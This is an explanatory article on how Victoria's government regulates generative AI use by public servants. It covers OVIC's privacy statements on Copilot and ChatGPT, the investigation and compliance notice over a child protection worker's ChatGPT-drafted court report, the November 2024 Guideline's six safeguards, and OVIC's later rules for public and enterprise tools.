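# Victorian Government guidance on generative AI use in the public service

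## Privacy law, the first warnings and the child-protection case, 2023 to 2024

Since 2023 the Australian state of Victoria has been developing rules on how its public servants may use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or other content in response to a typed request (a prompt). The products that come up most often are ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. The rules come from a guideline that the Department of Premier and Cabinet issued to all public bodies in November 2024, and from guidance by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state regulator for privacy, information security and freedom of information. OVIC acted first, working from a 2014 privacy law that predates chatbots of this kind by years.

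### Who the law binds and what it covers

The Victorian public sector covers all state departments and public entities. Its staff include teachers in public schools, child protection workers and the officials who write parole assessments. OVIC abbreviates the name to "VPS", which elsewhere can mean only the narrower public service of departments and offices. OVIC's guidance *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) applies to every body subject to both Part 3 and Part 4 of the Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014 (the PDP Act). Many bodies meet this test. In the 2024 round of data security plans, OVIC received 360 from public bodies and another 339 from small cemetery trusts, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

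Part 3 of the PDP Act covers personal information. Part 4 covers the security of public sector information, which is any information, personal or not, that a public body obtains, receives or holds. Health information falls under a separate law, the Health Records Act 2001.

The PDP Act defines personal information as recorded information or opinion, whether true or not, about a person whose identity is apparent or can reasonably be ascertained. Because the definition includes false information, a sentence that a chatbot makes up about a real client is personal information. Deleting the names from a case file may not take it outside the Act, because the remaining details can still identify a person.

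The Act contains ten Information Privacy Principles (IPPs). Five of them matter most here:

- IPP 1 (collection): an organisation may collect only the personal information it needs for its functions, must do so lawfully and fairly, and must tell people why.
- IPP 2 (use and disclosure): it may use or pass on the information only for the purpose for which it collected it, unless an exception applies.
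- IPP 3 (data quality): it must take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate, complete and up to date.
- IPP 4 (data security): it must take reasonable steps to protect the information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access or disclosure, and to destroy it when no longer needed.
- IPP 9 (transfer): it may send the information outside Victoria only on certain conditions.

OVIC backs these up by publishing statements, conciliating complaints, making preliminary inquiries and running formal investigations. If an organisation's breach of an IPP is serious, repeated or flagrant, OVIC can also serve a compliance notice under section 78 of the Act, which orders the organisation to take specified actions by specified dates. Ignoring a notice is an indictable offence, with a maximum penalty of 600 penalty units for an individual and 3,000 for a body corporate. (The state sets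 the dollar value of a penalty unit.) An affected organisation has 28 days to ask the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal for a review.

OVIC does not automatically issue a notice after a breach. After a ransomware attack on a community service organisation in July 2024, OVIC concluded that the organisation had not taken reasonable steps to protect personal information, but decided against a formal investigation because the organisation was already fixing the faults.

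### The first warnings

In October 2023 the Acting Information Commissioner issued a public statement on Copilot. Microsoft was due to offer the product from 1 November to organisations that already held certain Microsoft licences, and the regulator expected generative AI to become routine in government offices. OVIC's *Use of Microsoft 365 Copilot in the Victorian public sector* (2023) listed steps to take before using the tool. It did not ban Copilot or the use of personal information in it.

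Most of that list follows from how Copilot works. The 2023 version combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with access to the organisation's files, and could answer prompts using anything the user had permission to open. In OVIC's experience, access settings in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, were "frequently poorly managed". An employee might never have noticed that they could open files they shouldn't see. With Copilot, the same employee could ask for examples of past performance documents and get colleagues' actual performance plans.

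Organisations had to audit who could access what information before they switched Copilot on. They also had to carry out a privacy impact assessment (a structured check of how a project will affect people's privacy), turn off data sharing with Microsoft in certain products, train every user and prepare a plan for accidental disclosures. Organisations remained responsible and could not explain away a breach as "caused by the Gen-AI".

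The statement also contained a legal interpretation that OVIC has relied on since. When a tool generates new text about a person, the organisation has "collected" personal information afresh, and IPP 1 applies to that collection. In OVIC's example, a manager misses a Teams meeting and asks Copilot for a recap. The others at the meeting had gone on to discuss a different employee's request for family violence leave. Because the manager had no need to know about the request, the summary itself would probably breach IPP 1.

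Another of the invented examples closely resembles a later real case. A woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a department and asks for $20,000. An officer uses Copilot to cut it to two pages and forwards the summary, which understates the harm she described. The department reads only the summary, calls the matter trivial and offers $1,000.

Rachel Dixon, OVIC's Privacy and Data Protection Deputy Commissioner, raised similar worries in the press. Cosmos' *Using AI large language models for government work poses privacy risks* reported that she was particularly concerned about companies such as Microsoft and Google building AI models into office software that organisations already used.

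The regulator was much stricter about ChatGPT. OVIC's *Use of personal information with ChatGPT* (2024), a statement Dixon made in February 2024, required public bodies to ensure that staff and contractors did not use personal information with ChatGPT at all. It also prohibited using ChatGPT to formulate decisions, undertake assessments or take other administrative action that could have consequences for individuals. Any use of personal information with the tool counted as a security incident, which the organisation had to report to OVIC immediately.

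OVIC reasoned that IPPs 2, 4 and 9 apply when someone types a client's details into ChatGPT, because this discloses them to OpenAI, a company outside Victoria. OpenAI kept users' inputs indefinitely and trained its models on them. OVIC also reasoned that generating text about a person is a new collection of personal information, which may be unnecessary or unfair, and that the text may be wrong. Users could switch off history and training, but OVIC did not think this solved the problem, because OpenAI still held the material for 30 days and could review it, and the setting did not automatically carry over between browsers or devices.

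The rule was looser for non-personal information. Staff could use ChatGPT with it if it was already public or if disclosing it would not harm any person or organisation.

OVIC's ChatGPT statement said that public bodies should apply the same considerations to other forms of generative AI. Read literally, this would include Copilot, which OVIC had been willing to allow with personal information, after proper preparation, four months earlier. The statement does not address this point. Guidance that separates public tools from enterprise ones has since replaced both the statement and the earlier Copilot text, and OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) is now at the ChatGPT statement's old web address.

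### The child-protection case

The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing reported a child protection worker's use of ChatGPT to OVIC in December 2023, and OVIC opened a formal investigation in March 2024. The following account comes from OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024.

The department's Child Protection service investigates reports that a child is at risk of significant harm. In this case it had acted for a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care, and the service was seeking a final order. A worker wrote a Protection Application Report to support the application. These reports give the court Child Protection's assessment of the risks to a child and of the parents' capacity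 to keep the child safe.

The worker used ChatGPT to draft the report in or around September 2023, before either of OVIC's statements. The team manager reviewed it and signed it off, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a legal representative for the department read the report, noticed the strange language and doubted the risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, filed a replacement and told the people concerned.

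In the worst error, the report recorded one of the child's toys as part of the evidence about the father's sexual conduct, but later treated the same toy as a sign of the parents' strengths. It said they had provided "age-appropriate toys" and so supported the child's development. OVIC found that the report as a whole played down the danger to the child, but that the errors did not change any decision by Child Protection or the court.

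It was harder to settle whether the worker had typed personal information into ChatGPT. The worker admitted using the tool to save time and make the writing more professional, but said they had removed names and identifying details. Nobody could check this, because an employer's logs show only that someone opened the ChatGPT website, not what they typed or received. OVIC found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered personal information. Names appeared throughout the passages that looked machine-written, and colleagues said the worker had entered client names when showing them how the tool worked. It was also unlikely that a person trying to save time would have removed every identifying detail and then put it all back, especially a person who had missed the passage about the toy.

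This inference seems sound, but the accuracy findings do not depend on it. Even if the worker had entered no identifying information, ChatGPT had still produced false statements about real people, and those statements had gone to a court.

OVIC attributed the error to how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work. The Information Commissioner, Sean Morrison, said they "do not use reasoning or understand context" and only predict the most likely next words. He was describing the chatbots of 2023 in 2024, and models have become far more capable since. OVIC acknowledged that the risks might look different if models came to understand context better. A better model might have noticed what the toy meant, but the family's details would still have left the department's control.

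### How widespread was it?

Two figures from the investigation were widely repeated, though neither proves misuse. iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, for example, gave both.

The department reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a 12-month period and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft a document. The signs were mostly stylistic, such as American spelling, overly sophisticated wording and glowing descriptions of parents. The unit also had wider problems with the quality of its work, and reviewers often could not tell whether a poor passage came from a chatbot or from poor practice. Sometimes they disagreed about the same document. OVIC looked at nine samples and thought they suggested that ChatGPT use had gone beyond the one report and that staff had probably entered personal information. It agreed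 with the department that none of the samples had weakened a risk assessment as badly as that report had.

The second figure is that nearly 900 staff, almost 13 per cent of a workforce of about 7,000, opened the ChatGPT website on a department device between July and December 2023. Because this figure is based on visits, it would include someone who looked once out of curiosity and miss anyone who used a personal phone. In April 2024, the chief information officer wrote to all of these employees to ask what they used such tools for, and ten replied. Their answers included translation, essay writing and generating a macro for Outlook.

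The figures show that hundreds of the department's staff had at least tried the tool, but the department had no way to find out what they had done with it.

### Why the department was in breach

IPP 3.1 and IPP 4.1 both require organisations to take "reasonable steps", so one employee's wrongdoing was not enough to establish a breach. OVIC had to assess whether the department had taken reasonable steps beforehand to prevent inaccurate personal information (IPP 3.1) and unauthorised disclosure (IPP 4.1), given what was at stake. Child protection information is among the most sensitive that government holds, and a mistake can affect whether a child stays at home. OVIC also thought that the department should have been aware of the risks by then.

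The department pointed to its acceptable-use policy, its online privacy and security courses, its values, the code of conduct, human rights law and three sessions in May 2023 that had touched on generative AI. Those sessions were for managers and leaders only. The rest of the material was general, and OVIC did not accept that staff could work out from it whether or how to use a new kind of tool. The department noted that the worker had broken several provisions of the acceptable-use policy, but this did not excuse the department, which at the time had no specific rule on generative AI, no training on it for ordinary staff and no technical restriction. OVIC found serious breaches of both principles. Other principles may have been relevant, including IPP 9 on transfers outside Victoria, but OVIC confined its findings to these two.

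A compliance notice needed a further step, because its purpose is to secure compliance from then on. The regulator therefore looked at what the department had put in place since the incident. There was now something to look at. On 25 October 2023 the department had issued guidance to all staff, with a rule against entering personal, classified or otherwise sensitive information into public tools and a warning not to use them for child protection queries. (iTnews reported a finding that staff had received no specific training or guidance on generative AI. For guidance, that holds for the time of the incident but not for the period after October.)

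OVIC considered the guidance broadly fit for purpose but objected that the department had almost nothing else in place. The guidance told staff to avoid certain uses and then invited them to do their own risk assessment, which OVIC thought weakened it. Two lunchtime sessions drew 550 and 500 people, but dealt mainly with phishing and hackers. The department had begun to send automatic reminders to staff who opened generative AI tools. It could also block websites, but there was no evidence that it had blocked any of these tools. Because it could not see what staff typed, it could not know whether they were following the guidance. OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

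### The compliance notice

Dixon served the notice on 3 September 2024. It required the department to take six actions:

1. Direct Child Protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools, or tools that reach an outside model through a programming interface, in their official duties. The deadline was 17 September 2024, which OVIC later extended by a week.
2. Block 15 named tools for those staff, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026.
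3. Scan regularly for similar new tools over the same two years, so that it could block those as well.
4. Prevent Child Protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, again until 5 November 2026.
5. Notify OVIC as it put each of these measures in place, and explain how.
6. Report to OVIC on how well they were working, in March and September of 2025 and 2026.

The ban covered only Child Protection staff. The rest of the department remained under the existing guidance, although many other areas also handle sensitive information. The ban applied to text tools, and the list of sites to block left out AI features inside common search engines. Blocking a website on the department's systems also does not block it on a worker's own phone, where only the direction in the first action would apply. The fourth action, however, went further than OVIC's 2023 statement, under which a well-prepared organisation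 could adopt Copilot, because preparation was no longer enough for this group of staff. The department could apply to have the second, third or fourth action removed early, but OVIC warned that it would want the highest standard of verifiable evidence.

The department's secretary, Peta McCannon, accepted both breaches and undertook to make all reasonable efforts to carry out the actions on time. In a letter dated 18 September 2024, however, McCannon argued that it was impossible to confirm definitively that the worker had ever entered personal information, and that the investigation had not found that any staff had used generative AI "to generate content for sensitive work matters". McCannon also described the incident as isolated and use of the tools as "not prolific".

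OVIC replied in the published report that it had found the opposite. It concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, the worker had used ChatGPT to generate content for a very sensitive matter, a report to the Children's Court. OVIC's position is clearly stronger, partly because the department accepts in the same letter that there was an unauthorised use of ChatGPT in preparing that report. The department was right that nobody could be certain what the worker had typed, but OVIC only had to find what was more likely than not. The evidence does not settle whether the incident was "isolated", because the hundred ambiguous files neither establish a hundred incidents nor give good grounds for saying there was only one.

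When OVIC announced the findings, Morrison urged all public bodies to assess how their employees were using generative AI and to put controls in place.

Little is known about what became of the notice. The last of the four monitoring reports was due on 3 September 2026, and the blocking requirements ended two months later. In August 2026, the web page for OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) still offered only the original report. OVIC's annual report for 2024-25, when the first monitoring report was due, describes the case but gives no results. By early December 2026, no public account had appeared of whether OVIC had varied or extended the notice, or whether the department had kept the blocks once it was free to lift them. The notice set no end date for the direction to staff, and IPPs 3.1 and 4.1 still bind the department regardless of the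 notice.

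## The November 2024 guideline for all public bodies

On 27 November 2024, the Secretary of the Department of Premier and Cabinet, Jeremi Moule, issued rules for most of the Victorian public sector. OVIC had served its compliance notice, which applied to one service in one department, twelve weeks earlier. The Department of Premier and Cabinet's *The safe and responsible use of Generative AI* (2024; the Guideline) lets staff use generative AI for official work if they and their organisations observe six safeguards. A companion web page from the Victorian Government (the practical guidance) adds lists of dos and don'ts and example scenarios.

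### Legal force and coverage

Moule made the Guideline under section 36A of the Public Administration Act 2004, which allows the Secretary to issue guidelines on the "administrative operations" of public bodies. A body may depart from such a guideline, but its head must give the Secretary written reasons if it does so or intends to.

This adds fairly little for a department. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *The public sector and public sector governance* (2024) states that government policies already bind departments unless they conflict with a particular statutory power or duty. Public entities have more independence and should have regard to government policy, but section 36A also obliges them to give reasons if they depart from a guideline. The Guideline sets no deadline for the reasons, does not require anyone to publish them, and does not specify what happens if the Secretary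 finds them unconvincing.

The Secretary cannot use section 36A to govern how a public entity exercises "a discretion in the performance of its functions", according to a 2014 note titled *Public Administration Act*, which the Department of Environment and Primary Industries wrote for the boards of its agencies. The Secretary can therefore set rules for the software that a licensing body's staff use to draft letters, but probably not for how that body decides a licence application.

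The Guideline contains no penalties of its own. It warns that a breach may also breach a code of conduct or an Act such as the PDP Act, so any sanction would come from an employer or a regulator under those rules.

The guideline covers public service bodies (the departments, the administrative offices and the Victorian Public Sector Commission) and public entities (mostly bodies set up by statute or by a minister to carry out a public function). It applies to their employees, contractors, consultants and volunteers who have access to public sector information. Its rules are a minimum that particular sectors can add to. Schools, for example, follow a guideline from the Department of Education, and the Victorian Department of Health's *Artificial Intelligence in Victorian Public Health Services* gives health services their own governance documents.

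Special bodies, which the Act exempts from some of its requirements, are only encouraged to adopt the Guideline, where appropriate and where they have no policy of their own. OVIC, whose staff work under the code of conduct for special bodies, wrote a stricter policy, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Policy and Procedures* (2025), which treats the Guideline as a minimum. OVIC staff may use only tools that the Information Commissioner has approved, and may not use even those to inform a decision that affects anyone.

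### The six safeguards

In order, the safeguards are:

1. Staff use agency-approved tools ahead of publicly available ones.
2. Staff enter only publicly available information into tools that their organisation has not approved. Into an approved tool, they enter nothing above the protective marking that the organisation has set for it.
3. Organisations make sure that staff know their responsibilities and the risks of both kinds of tool.
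4. Organisations are responsible for monitoring the use of both kinds of tool.
5. Staff remain responsible and accountable for the accuracy and quality of their work.
6. Staff continue to meet their other obligations, including those on privacy, health information, freedom of information, human rights, public records, conduct and intellectual property.

(The Victorian Government's web version splits the second safeguard in two, so its list has seven items.)

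The first safeguard sets an order of preference but does not ban public tools. The guideline also requires bodies to inform staff and monitor use, which the families department had largely not done when one of its child protection workers used ChatGPT.

### What staff may enter

What an employee may enter depends first on whether their own organisation has approved the tool. A tool approved only by another department counts as unapproved, and employees may enter only publicly available information into it. The Guideline defines publicly available information as public sector information that is already publicly known or approved for public release.

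This is stricter than OVIC's first rule on ChatGPT, which also let staff enter non-personal information if disclosing it would do no harm. A memo about office parking, with no names in it, might have passed that test, but it fails the Guideline's test if it hasn't been released. OVIC has since adopted the stricter rule, and its June 2026 guidance on public tools cites the Guideline for it.

The practical guidance is narrower still, telling staff not to enter anything that isn't in a "publicly available publication". Read literally, this would stop staff from entering a media release that a minister's office has cleared for publication the next day, which the Guideline allows. The Guideline should presumably prevail, since the Secretary made it under statute and the practical guidance exists to support it.

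Staff may use approved tools only with information up to a set protective marking, a label such as OFFICIAL or OFFICIAL: Sensitive that shows how carefully a document must be handled. Each organisation chooses the highest marking it will allow in each tool, so two departments can set different limits for the same product. The practical guidance also limits staff to the tool's permitted purpose and to uses that fit its privacy and security assessments. Privacy law applies separately, so a low marking on a client's file does not by itself allow the organisation to use that client's details for a new purpose.

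Before approving a tool, an organisation must complete privacy, cyber security and legal assessments under its existing information technology procedures. It must also consider the Guideline, the national framework for AI assurance in government and a Victorian framework that the government had not yet released. The Guideline lets each organisation decide how detailed the assessments should be and does not specify how often to repeat them. It does not require a central body to approve tools or keep a list of them.

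OVIC's procedure for its own staff shows how demanding approval can be. A team that wants a tool writes a business case, which must include the cost of checking the output as well as the licence fee. A deputy commissioner endorses the case in principle. The team then prepares a security risk assessment, a privacy impact assessment if personal information is involved, and a human rights assessment if the use might limit anyone's rights. The Information Commissioner makes the final decision, and the team reviews the case every year. The register of approved tools attached to the published policy has no entries.

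### Who answers for the output

Staff remain accountable for what they produce, including advice and decisions. The practical guidance tells them to check facts against verifiable sources, to treat AI as only one input to their work, and not to ask a tool a question if they cannot independently verify the answer. In one official example, an employee is allowed to use a tool to summarise a 500-page think-tank report. The report is public, the employee knows the subject well enough to notice mistakes, and they check the summary against the pages it cites.

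The organisation remains answerable too, as the families department was in the child-protection case.

### Disclosure and records

None of the six safeguards expressly requires anyone to disclose that they used AI. Staff must consider Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which include transparency, before they use a tool, but this is weaker than a requirement to disclose.

Under the practical guidance, staff should attribute any AI-generated content to the tool that produced it, label AI analysis as such and ask everyone's permission before turning on AI note-taking in a meeting. These instructions have a softer status, because staff "are to have regard to" the guidance, which is presented as general advice. An organisation can make the guidance more binding by writing it into its own rules, as the Government Solicitor's Office did. *National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence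 in Government*, by two of the office's lawyers, Stathy and Flower, lists the practical guidance among the documents that the office's AI policy adopts.

The attribution instruction also does not specify any wording or a minimum amount of AI content. It applies equally to someone who uses a tool to tidy two sentences of a briefing and someone who uses it to write the whole document. It is unclear whether a public body must tell a member of the public that AI drafted the letter they received, or whether a note on the internal file would be enough.

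The rules on records are firmer, and older. Public Record Office Victoria's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Recordkeeping* (2024), a policy that took effect nine months before the Guideline and runs until February 2029, applies to all public offices. Content that staff create with AI is a public record, and public offices must capture, manage and dispose of it under the state's recordkeeping standards. They must also document:

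- which tools they use, for what, how and why
- what information each tool can reach, and what it must not
- the risks, such as those to confidentiality or intellectual property.

A suitably skilled and authorised person must oversee accuracy checks, and a person must also oversee disposal. The head of the organisation is ultimately responsible for its records. How much detail an organisation needs depends on the risk. Public Record Office Victoria's web page on generative AI calls for records showing that someone has checked the facts and that the content is current, appropriate and lawful.

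The practical guidance also says that individual staff who put AI content into an official document should keep both that content and the information they used to generate it. Such a record would have helped OVIC in the child-protection case. But the employee has to make the record, and someone who has just broken the rules by entering a client's name has little reason to keep the evidence.

### Four official scenarios

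The practical guidance applies the rules to hypothetical scenarios and gives a yes-or-no answer for each. Some answers depend on facts that the scenarios leave out.

In the spreadsheet scenario, an employee asks an approved tool to analyse project data that contains no personal, sensitive or health information, then reviews the result. The guidance allows this under its rule on approved tools, because the organisation has approved this one for official work that does not involve those kinds of information. Checking the output meets the accountability rule, and the guidance includes a reminder to label the analysis. However, the scenario does not give the spreadsheet's protective marking. A spreadsheet of unannounced budget figures might contain no personal information and still be above the tool's limit. The employee could not use a public tool for this task unless the data were already public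 or cleared for release.

In another example, nobody is free to take minutes at an online team meeting, so the host turns on an AI feature in the organisation's approved meeting software. The host first asks everyone's permission and reminds them to avoid sensitive topics. This use is also allowed because the tool is approved, but only the practical guidance adds the requirement to get permission. The host should switch the feature off if anyone withdraws consent, check the notes for errors and limit who can open them.

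The scenario moves too quickly from approved meeting software to an approved AI tool, because the Guideline's definition of an approved tool extends to individual "features". An organisation that approved its meeting software years ago may never have assessed the note-taker that the supplier added later. OVIC has closed this gap for its own staff by requiring them to leave new AI features in existing software switched off and report them to the IT helpdesk.

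In the difficult stakeholder scenario, an employee wants to send a firm but polite reply on a sensitive matter and pastes the whole email chain into a generative AI tool. The official answer is that this is not allowed, because the emails are sensitive and not public, and the tool might share them with other users. This follows from the rule on unapproved tools, but the answer is too broad because the scenario does not say what kind of tool it is. If the organisation had approved the tool for emails with that marking and for that purpose, the information rule would not prevent this, and the employee would mainly have to check the draft and meet their privacy obligations.

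A procurement panel member also may not upload several vendors' proposals to a public tool and ask it to summarise and rank them. The information rule alone prohibits this, because the proposals are confidential. The practical guidance adds that the panel member could not explain how the tool arrived at its ranking, and that the tool would be unlikely to apply the government's procurement policies properly.

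Using an approved tool might solve the confidentiality problem, but the ranking would still be an assessment with consequences for the vendors. Under the practical guidance, staff should not use AI for such assessments. A summary that the panel checked against the proposals would be easier to defend, but the scenario does not cover that case.

### Gaps in the text

The Guideline's most important prohibition is that staff "should not" have generative AI decide matters or carry out assessments, or use it for "other administrative actions". Oddly, it appears in the introductory description of generative AI, between an explanation of how the technology learns from training data and a list of well-known products. It is not one of the six safeguards that the Guideline attaches to its permission to use AI.

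The sentence probably still counts as part of the guideline. Section 36A requires reasons for operating inconsistently with the guideline, presumably including any part of it, so the head of a department that let a chatbot decide grant applications would have to give the Secretary reasons. But the head could argue from the sentence's placement that it is only background. A public entity might also argue that the Secretary cannot use section 36A to control how the entity exercises a discretion. Listing the sentence as a seventh safeguard would have dealt with the first argument but not the second.

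The wording is also too broad. Taken literally, "other administrative actions" would stop an employee from using a chatbot to help find a workshop venue, which the practical guidance expressly allows. That guidance has a more workable version, which covers only actions that may have consequences for individuals, groups or organisations.

The Guideline leaves open how far AI may help a person to decide. It warns that relying on unverified AI content to support a decision could be a breach, which suggests that verified content is acceptable. The state's auditor seems to read it this way. *Use of generative artificial intelligence in the Victorian public sector*, the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's outline of a planned audit, states that public servants can use AI for complex work that may become the basis for government decisions. A draft risk assessment, like the one in the child-protection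 case, is harder to classify because it supports a decision that someone else will make but is also an assessment.

The Guideline is also inconsistent on monitoring. Under the fourth safeguard, organisations are "responsible for monitoring" the use of AI tools. Under the implementation section, they "may monitor" their staff's use, in line with OVIC's surveillance principles, and should consider monitoring tools on their networks to help with reporting. The best reading is that an organisation must do some monitoring of overall AI use but may choose whether to monitor individuals. However, the Guideline does not draw that distinction, and an organisation that did very little monitoring could cite the word "may". The Guideline also sets no minimum standard, so even logging visits to the ChatGPT website, without recording what staff type, might count as monitoring.

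The Guideline has no specific rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software instead of only producing text. Its loosely worded sentence about administrative actions applies most directly to an agent that lodges a form or changes a client's file. Public Record Office Victoria does cover agents, and calls for records showing that an agent's actions were lawful and properly authorised.

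Organisations do not have to publish a register of their AI tools or uses. They must document them for recordkeeping, but they need not send the Department of Premier and Cabinet a list of what they have approved. The Secretary is told only about departures from the Guideline, and only if the heads of organisations report them. Outsiders therefore have no easy way to learn which tools a department allows, or how sensitive the information in them may be.

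The Victorian Auditor-General's Office planned an independent audit of compliance with the safeguards for the 2027–28 financial year, which starts more than two and a half years after the Guideline took effect. Its *Using artificial intelligence in the public sector* describes another audit, for 2028–29, of whether agencies are helping staff to use AI responsibly. It is unclear whether this replaces the earlier one.

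### Current status and the missing assurance framework

Issue 1.0 of the Guideline appears to still be in force. The department promised to review it periodically and take any changes back to the Victorian Secretaries Board, which had endorsed the original. No second issue is known, and OVIC was still citing the Guideline as the government's position in June 2026.

Organisations are supposed to consider a Victorian AI assurance framework when they approve a tool, but the framework does not appear to have been released. In June 2026 the practical guidance still described it as under development by the Department of Government Services, and encouraged staff to use the national framework in the meantime.

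In late 2025, responding to a review of the public service, the Victorian Government announced plans for an AI Centre of Excellence led by the same department. The Department of Government Services (2026) also has funding for an AI Advisory Committee, according to its corporate plan of 31 August 2026. Either body might eventually help organisations assess tools, but neither is the promised framework. Until that framework is released, each organisation has to adapt the national framework and its own procedures to decide which tools are safe to approve.

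## Rules for public and enterprise tools, and a change of government, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, about four months after the Guideline, OVIC replaced its statements on Copilot and ChatGPT with two documents. One covers all publicly available generative AI tools, and the other covers enterprise tools, which an organisation buys and runs inside its own managed systems. OVIC revised both in June 2026, mainly to change its position on decision-making.

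### From products to types of tool

OVIC separates the two kinds of tool because their risks differ. Someone who types a client's details into a public tool sends them to an outside company, usually with few controls on what happens to them. An enterprise tool can keep the details inside the organisation, but it also draws on the organisation's files and may show their contents to staff who should not see them.

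Product names no longer reliably indicate these risks. ChatGPT now appears in both documents. OVIC lists the free version as a public tool, along with the free versions of Claude, Gemini, Grammarly and others, while ChatGPT Enterprise is an enterprise tool, as is an organisation's own version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. An employee who pays for a personal ChatGPT account is still using a public tool, because the definition covers anything people can reach through a browser or an app, and the organisation has not bought the account.

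The Guideline's limits depend on whether the organisation has approved the tool, while OVIC's depend on how the organisation bought and runs it. If a department approved a free chatbot for drafting event notices, the Guideline would let it set the highest protective marking allowed in that tool, but OVIC would still limit staff to information that is already public or cleared for release. Following OVIC is safer because a department's approval does not excuse a breach of the PDP Act.

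DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company of the same name, is the one product that still has its own rule. The Victorian and Australian governments had both banned it by the time OVIC published *Use of personal information with publicly available Generative AI tools* (2025). OVIC mentions the ban in a footnote but does not describe its terms.

### Minimum expectations

The main expectations in the current documents are:

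| | Public tools | Enterprise tools |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | None | Allowed where the use complies with the IPPs |
| Other information | Only what is already public or cleared for release | Whatever the organisation permits after assessing the risks |
| Security risk assessment | Before use | Before buying and connecting the tool |
| Privacy impact assessment | Unnecessary if staff enter no personal information | Separate ones for separate uses or business units |
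| Training | Permitted tools, purposes and information | Prompts, checking output, permitted uses and information |
| Notifying OVIC | Whenever someone enters personal or unreleased information | Privacy and security incidents, under OVIC's notification scheme |

Organisations should also write policies for both kinds of tool and keep reviewing the risks. For public tools, they should read the provider's terms and require staff to check the output. For enterprise tools, they should limit data sharing with the supplier and prepare a plan for accidental disclosures and misuse.

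Both documents are general guidance, so missing one of these expectations does not automatically break the law. But the IPPs on accuracy and security require "reasonable steps", and an organisation that ignored the regulator's published list would struggle to show it had taken them. One item is a firm duty. Before an organisation brings in an enterprise tool, its head must assess the security risks and ensure that it meets the Victorian Protective Data Security Standards, the state's mandatory security rules. This duty extends to contractors.

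The notification rule for public tools has widened since 2024, when OVIC's ChatGPT statement required organisations to report any use of personal information. Organisations should now also report the use of unreleased information that isn't about an individual, even if it is harmless, such as an internal memo about office parking.

OVIC considers that a single privacy impact assessment for the whole organisation is unlikely to be enough for enterprise tools. A department that gives Copilot to its recruitment and complaints teams, for instance, would need to assess each use separately, because the teams hold different information and can do different kinds of harm with it. The department may also conclude from an assessment that a high-risk team should not have the tool at all, as OVIC decided about Child Protection in 2024.

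Organisations should also review who can open what in every system they connect to the tool. OVIC says misconfigured access is one of the most common causes of the data breaches that organisations report to it, citing its incident report for the second half of 2022. That was before Microsoft offered Copilot, so the report shows an existing weakness, not one that AI caused. Even with correct settings, a tool can give an employee information that they are entitled to see but have never come across. If they don't know why the organisation collected it, they can't judge whether IPP 2 allows them to use it.

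### Generated text as a new collection

OVIC has kept its 2023 view that an organisation makes a new collection of personal information whenever a tool generates text about someone. This matters for enterprise tools because it applies even if nothing leaves the organisation. If a recruiter asks Copilot to summarise an applicant's CV, the summary is a new collection even though the organisation already holds the CV.

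The IPPs therefore apply to the summary as well as the CV. The organisation must need the summary for one of its functions, tell the applicant about the collection and take reasonable steps to make sure the summary is accurate.

OVIC applies this view in an invented example about a public school. A teacher enters a term's notes about a student into a public tool and asks for an email to the parents. The teacher dislikes the tone and regenerates the email. The new version gives a different opinion of the student, and the teacher sends it. The parents question the opinions, ask who wrote them, and object that the school had no need to create them this way.

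OVIC finds breaches of IPP 1 on necessity, fairness and notice, and of IPPs 4 and 9 because the notes went to a company that stores its data outside Australia. The findings on IPPs 4 and 9 are straightforward. The reasoning on IPP 1 is too quick, because OVIC infers a breach from the fact of a new collection. A new collection is lawful if it is necessary and fair, and writing to parents about a child's behaviour is an ordinary part of a teacher's job. A better reason for calling this collection unfair is that the opinion wasn't really the teacher's, since it changed when the teacher asked for a different tone.

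The duty to give notice is the hardest to meet in practice. OVIC concedes that it may be difficult with public tools, partly because an organisation often doesn't know, when it collects someone's details, that an employee will later put them into a chatbot. For enterprise tools, it advises organisations to explain in their privacy policies how AI handles personal information, especially if the output will inform decisions about people. An organisation could presumably also mention planned AI uses in its collection notices, but this wouldn't cover uses nobody had thought of yet.

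### The complaint summary

OVIC's example of the $20,000 complaint, first used in 2023, shows how these duties work together. A regulator's complaint officer reads once through a woman's 20-page complaint about a government department, uses an enterprise tool to cut it to two pages, and emails the result to the department.

The department accepts that the conduct occurred as alleged but calls it trivial and offers $1,000. The complainant refuses, and the regulator closes the complaint because the parties cannot resolve it. When she asks how a government body could have read her complaint and cared so little, the officer explains that the department received an AI summary and gives her a copy. She believes the summary left out crucial allegations and played down the harm.

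OVIC considers that the regulator, not the department, has probably breached IPP 3. The regulator collected new personal information about the complainant when it generated the summary. It then used that information and disclosed it to the department without taking reasonable steps to ensure it was accurate and complete.

No information leaked to an outside company. But any two-page summary of a 20-page complaint leaves out most of it, whoever writes it and even if every sentence is true, so the officer needed to check that the important parts were included. The officer had read the complaint and could have done this. It would also have helped to send the full complaint with the summary, or to show the complainant the summary before sending it. A privacy impact assessment specifically for complaint handling might have led the regulator to require one of these steps.

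OVIC doesn't say whether the regulator should reopen the case. The complainant learns what happened only because she asks, and by then the regulator has closed the case.

### Decision-making: from prohibition to caution

In March 2025 OVIC expected organisations to ensure that nobody used enterprise tools to "make decisions, undertake assessments, or for other administrative functions" that might have consequences for individuals. Since June 2026, OVIC has instead told them to "be careful" with uses that may significantly affect someone. This is a change of policy, although OVIC describes it as a clarification in its version history. It replaces a prohibition with a caution that applies only where the effect may be significant.

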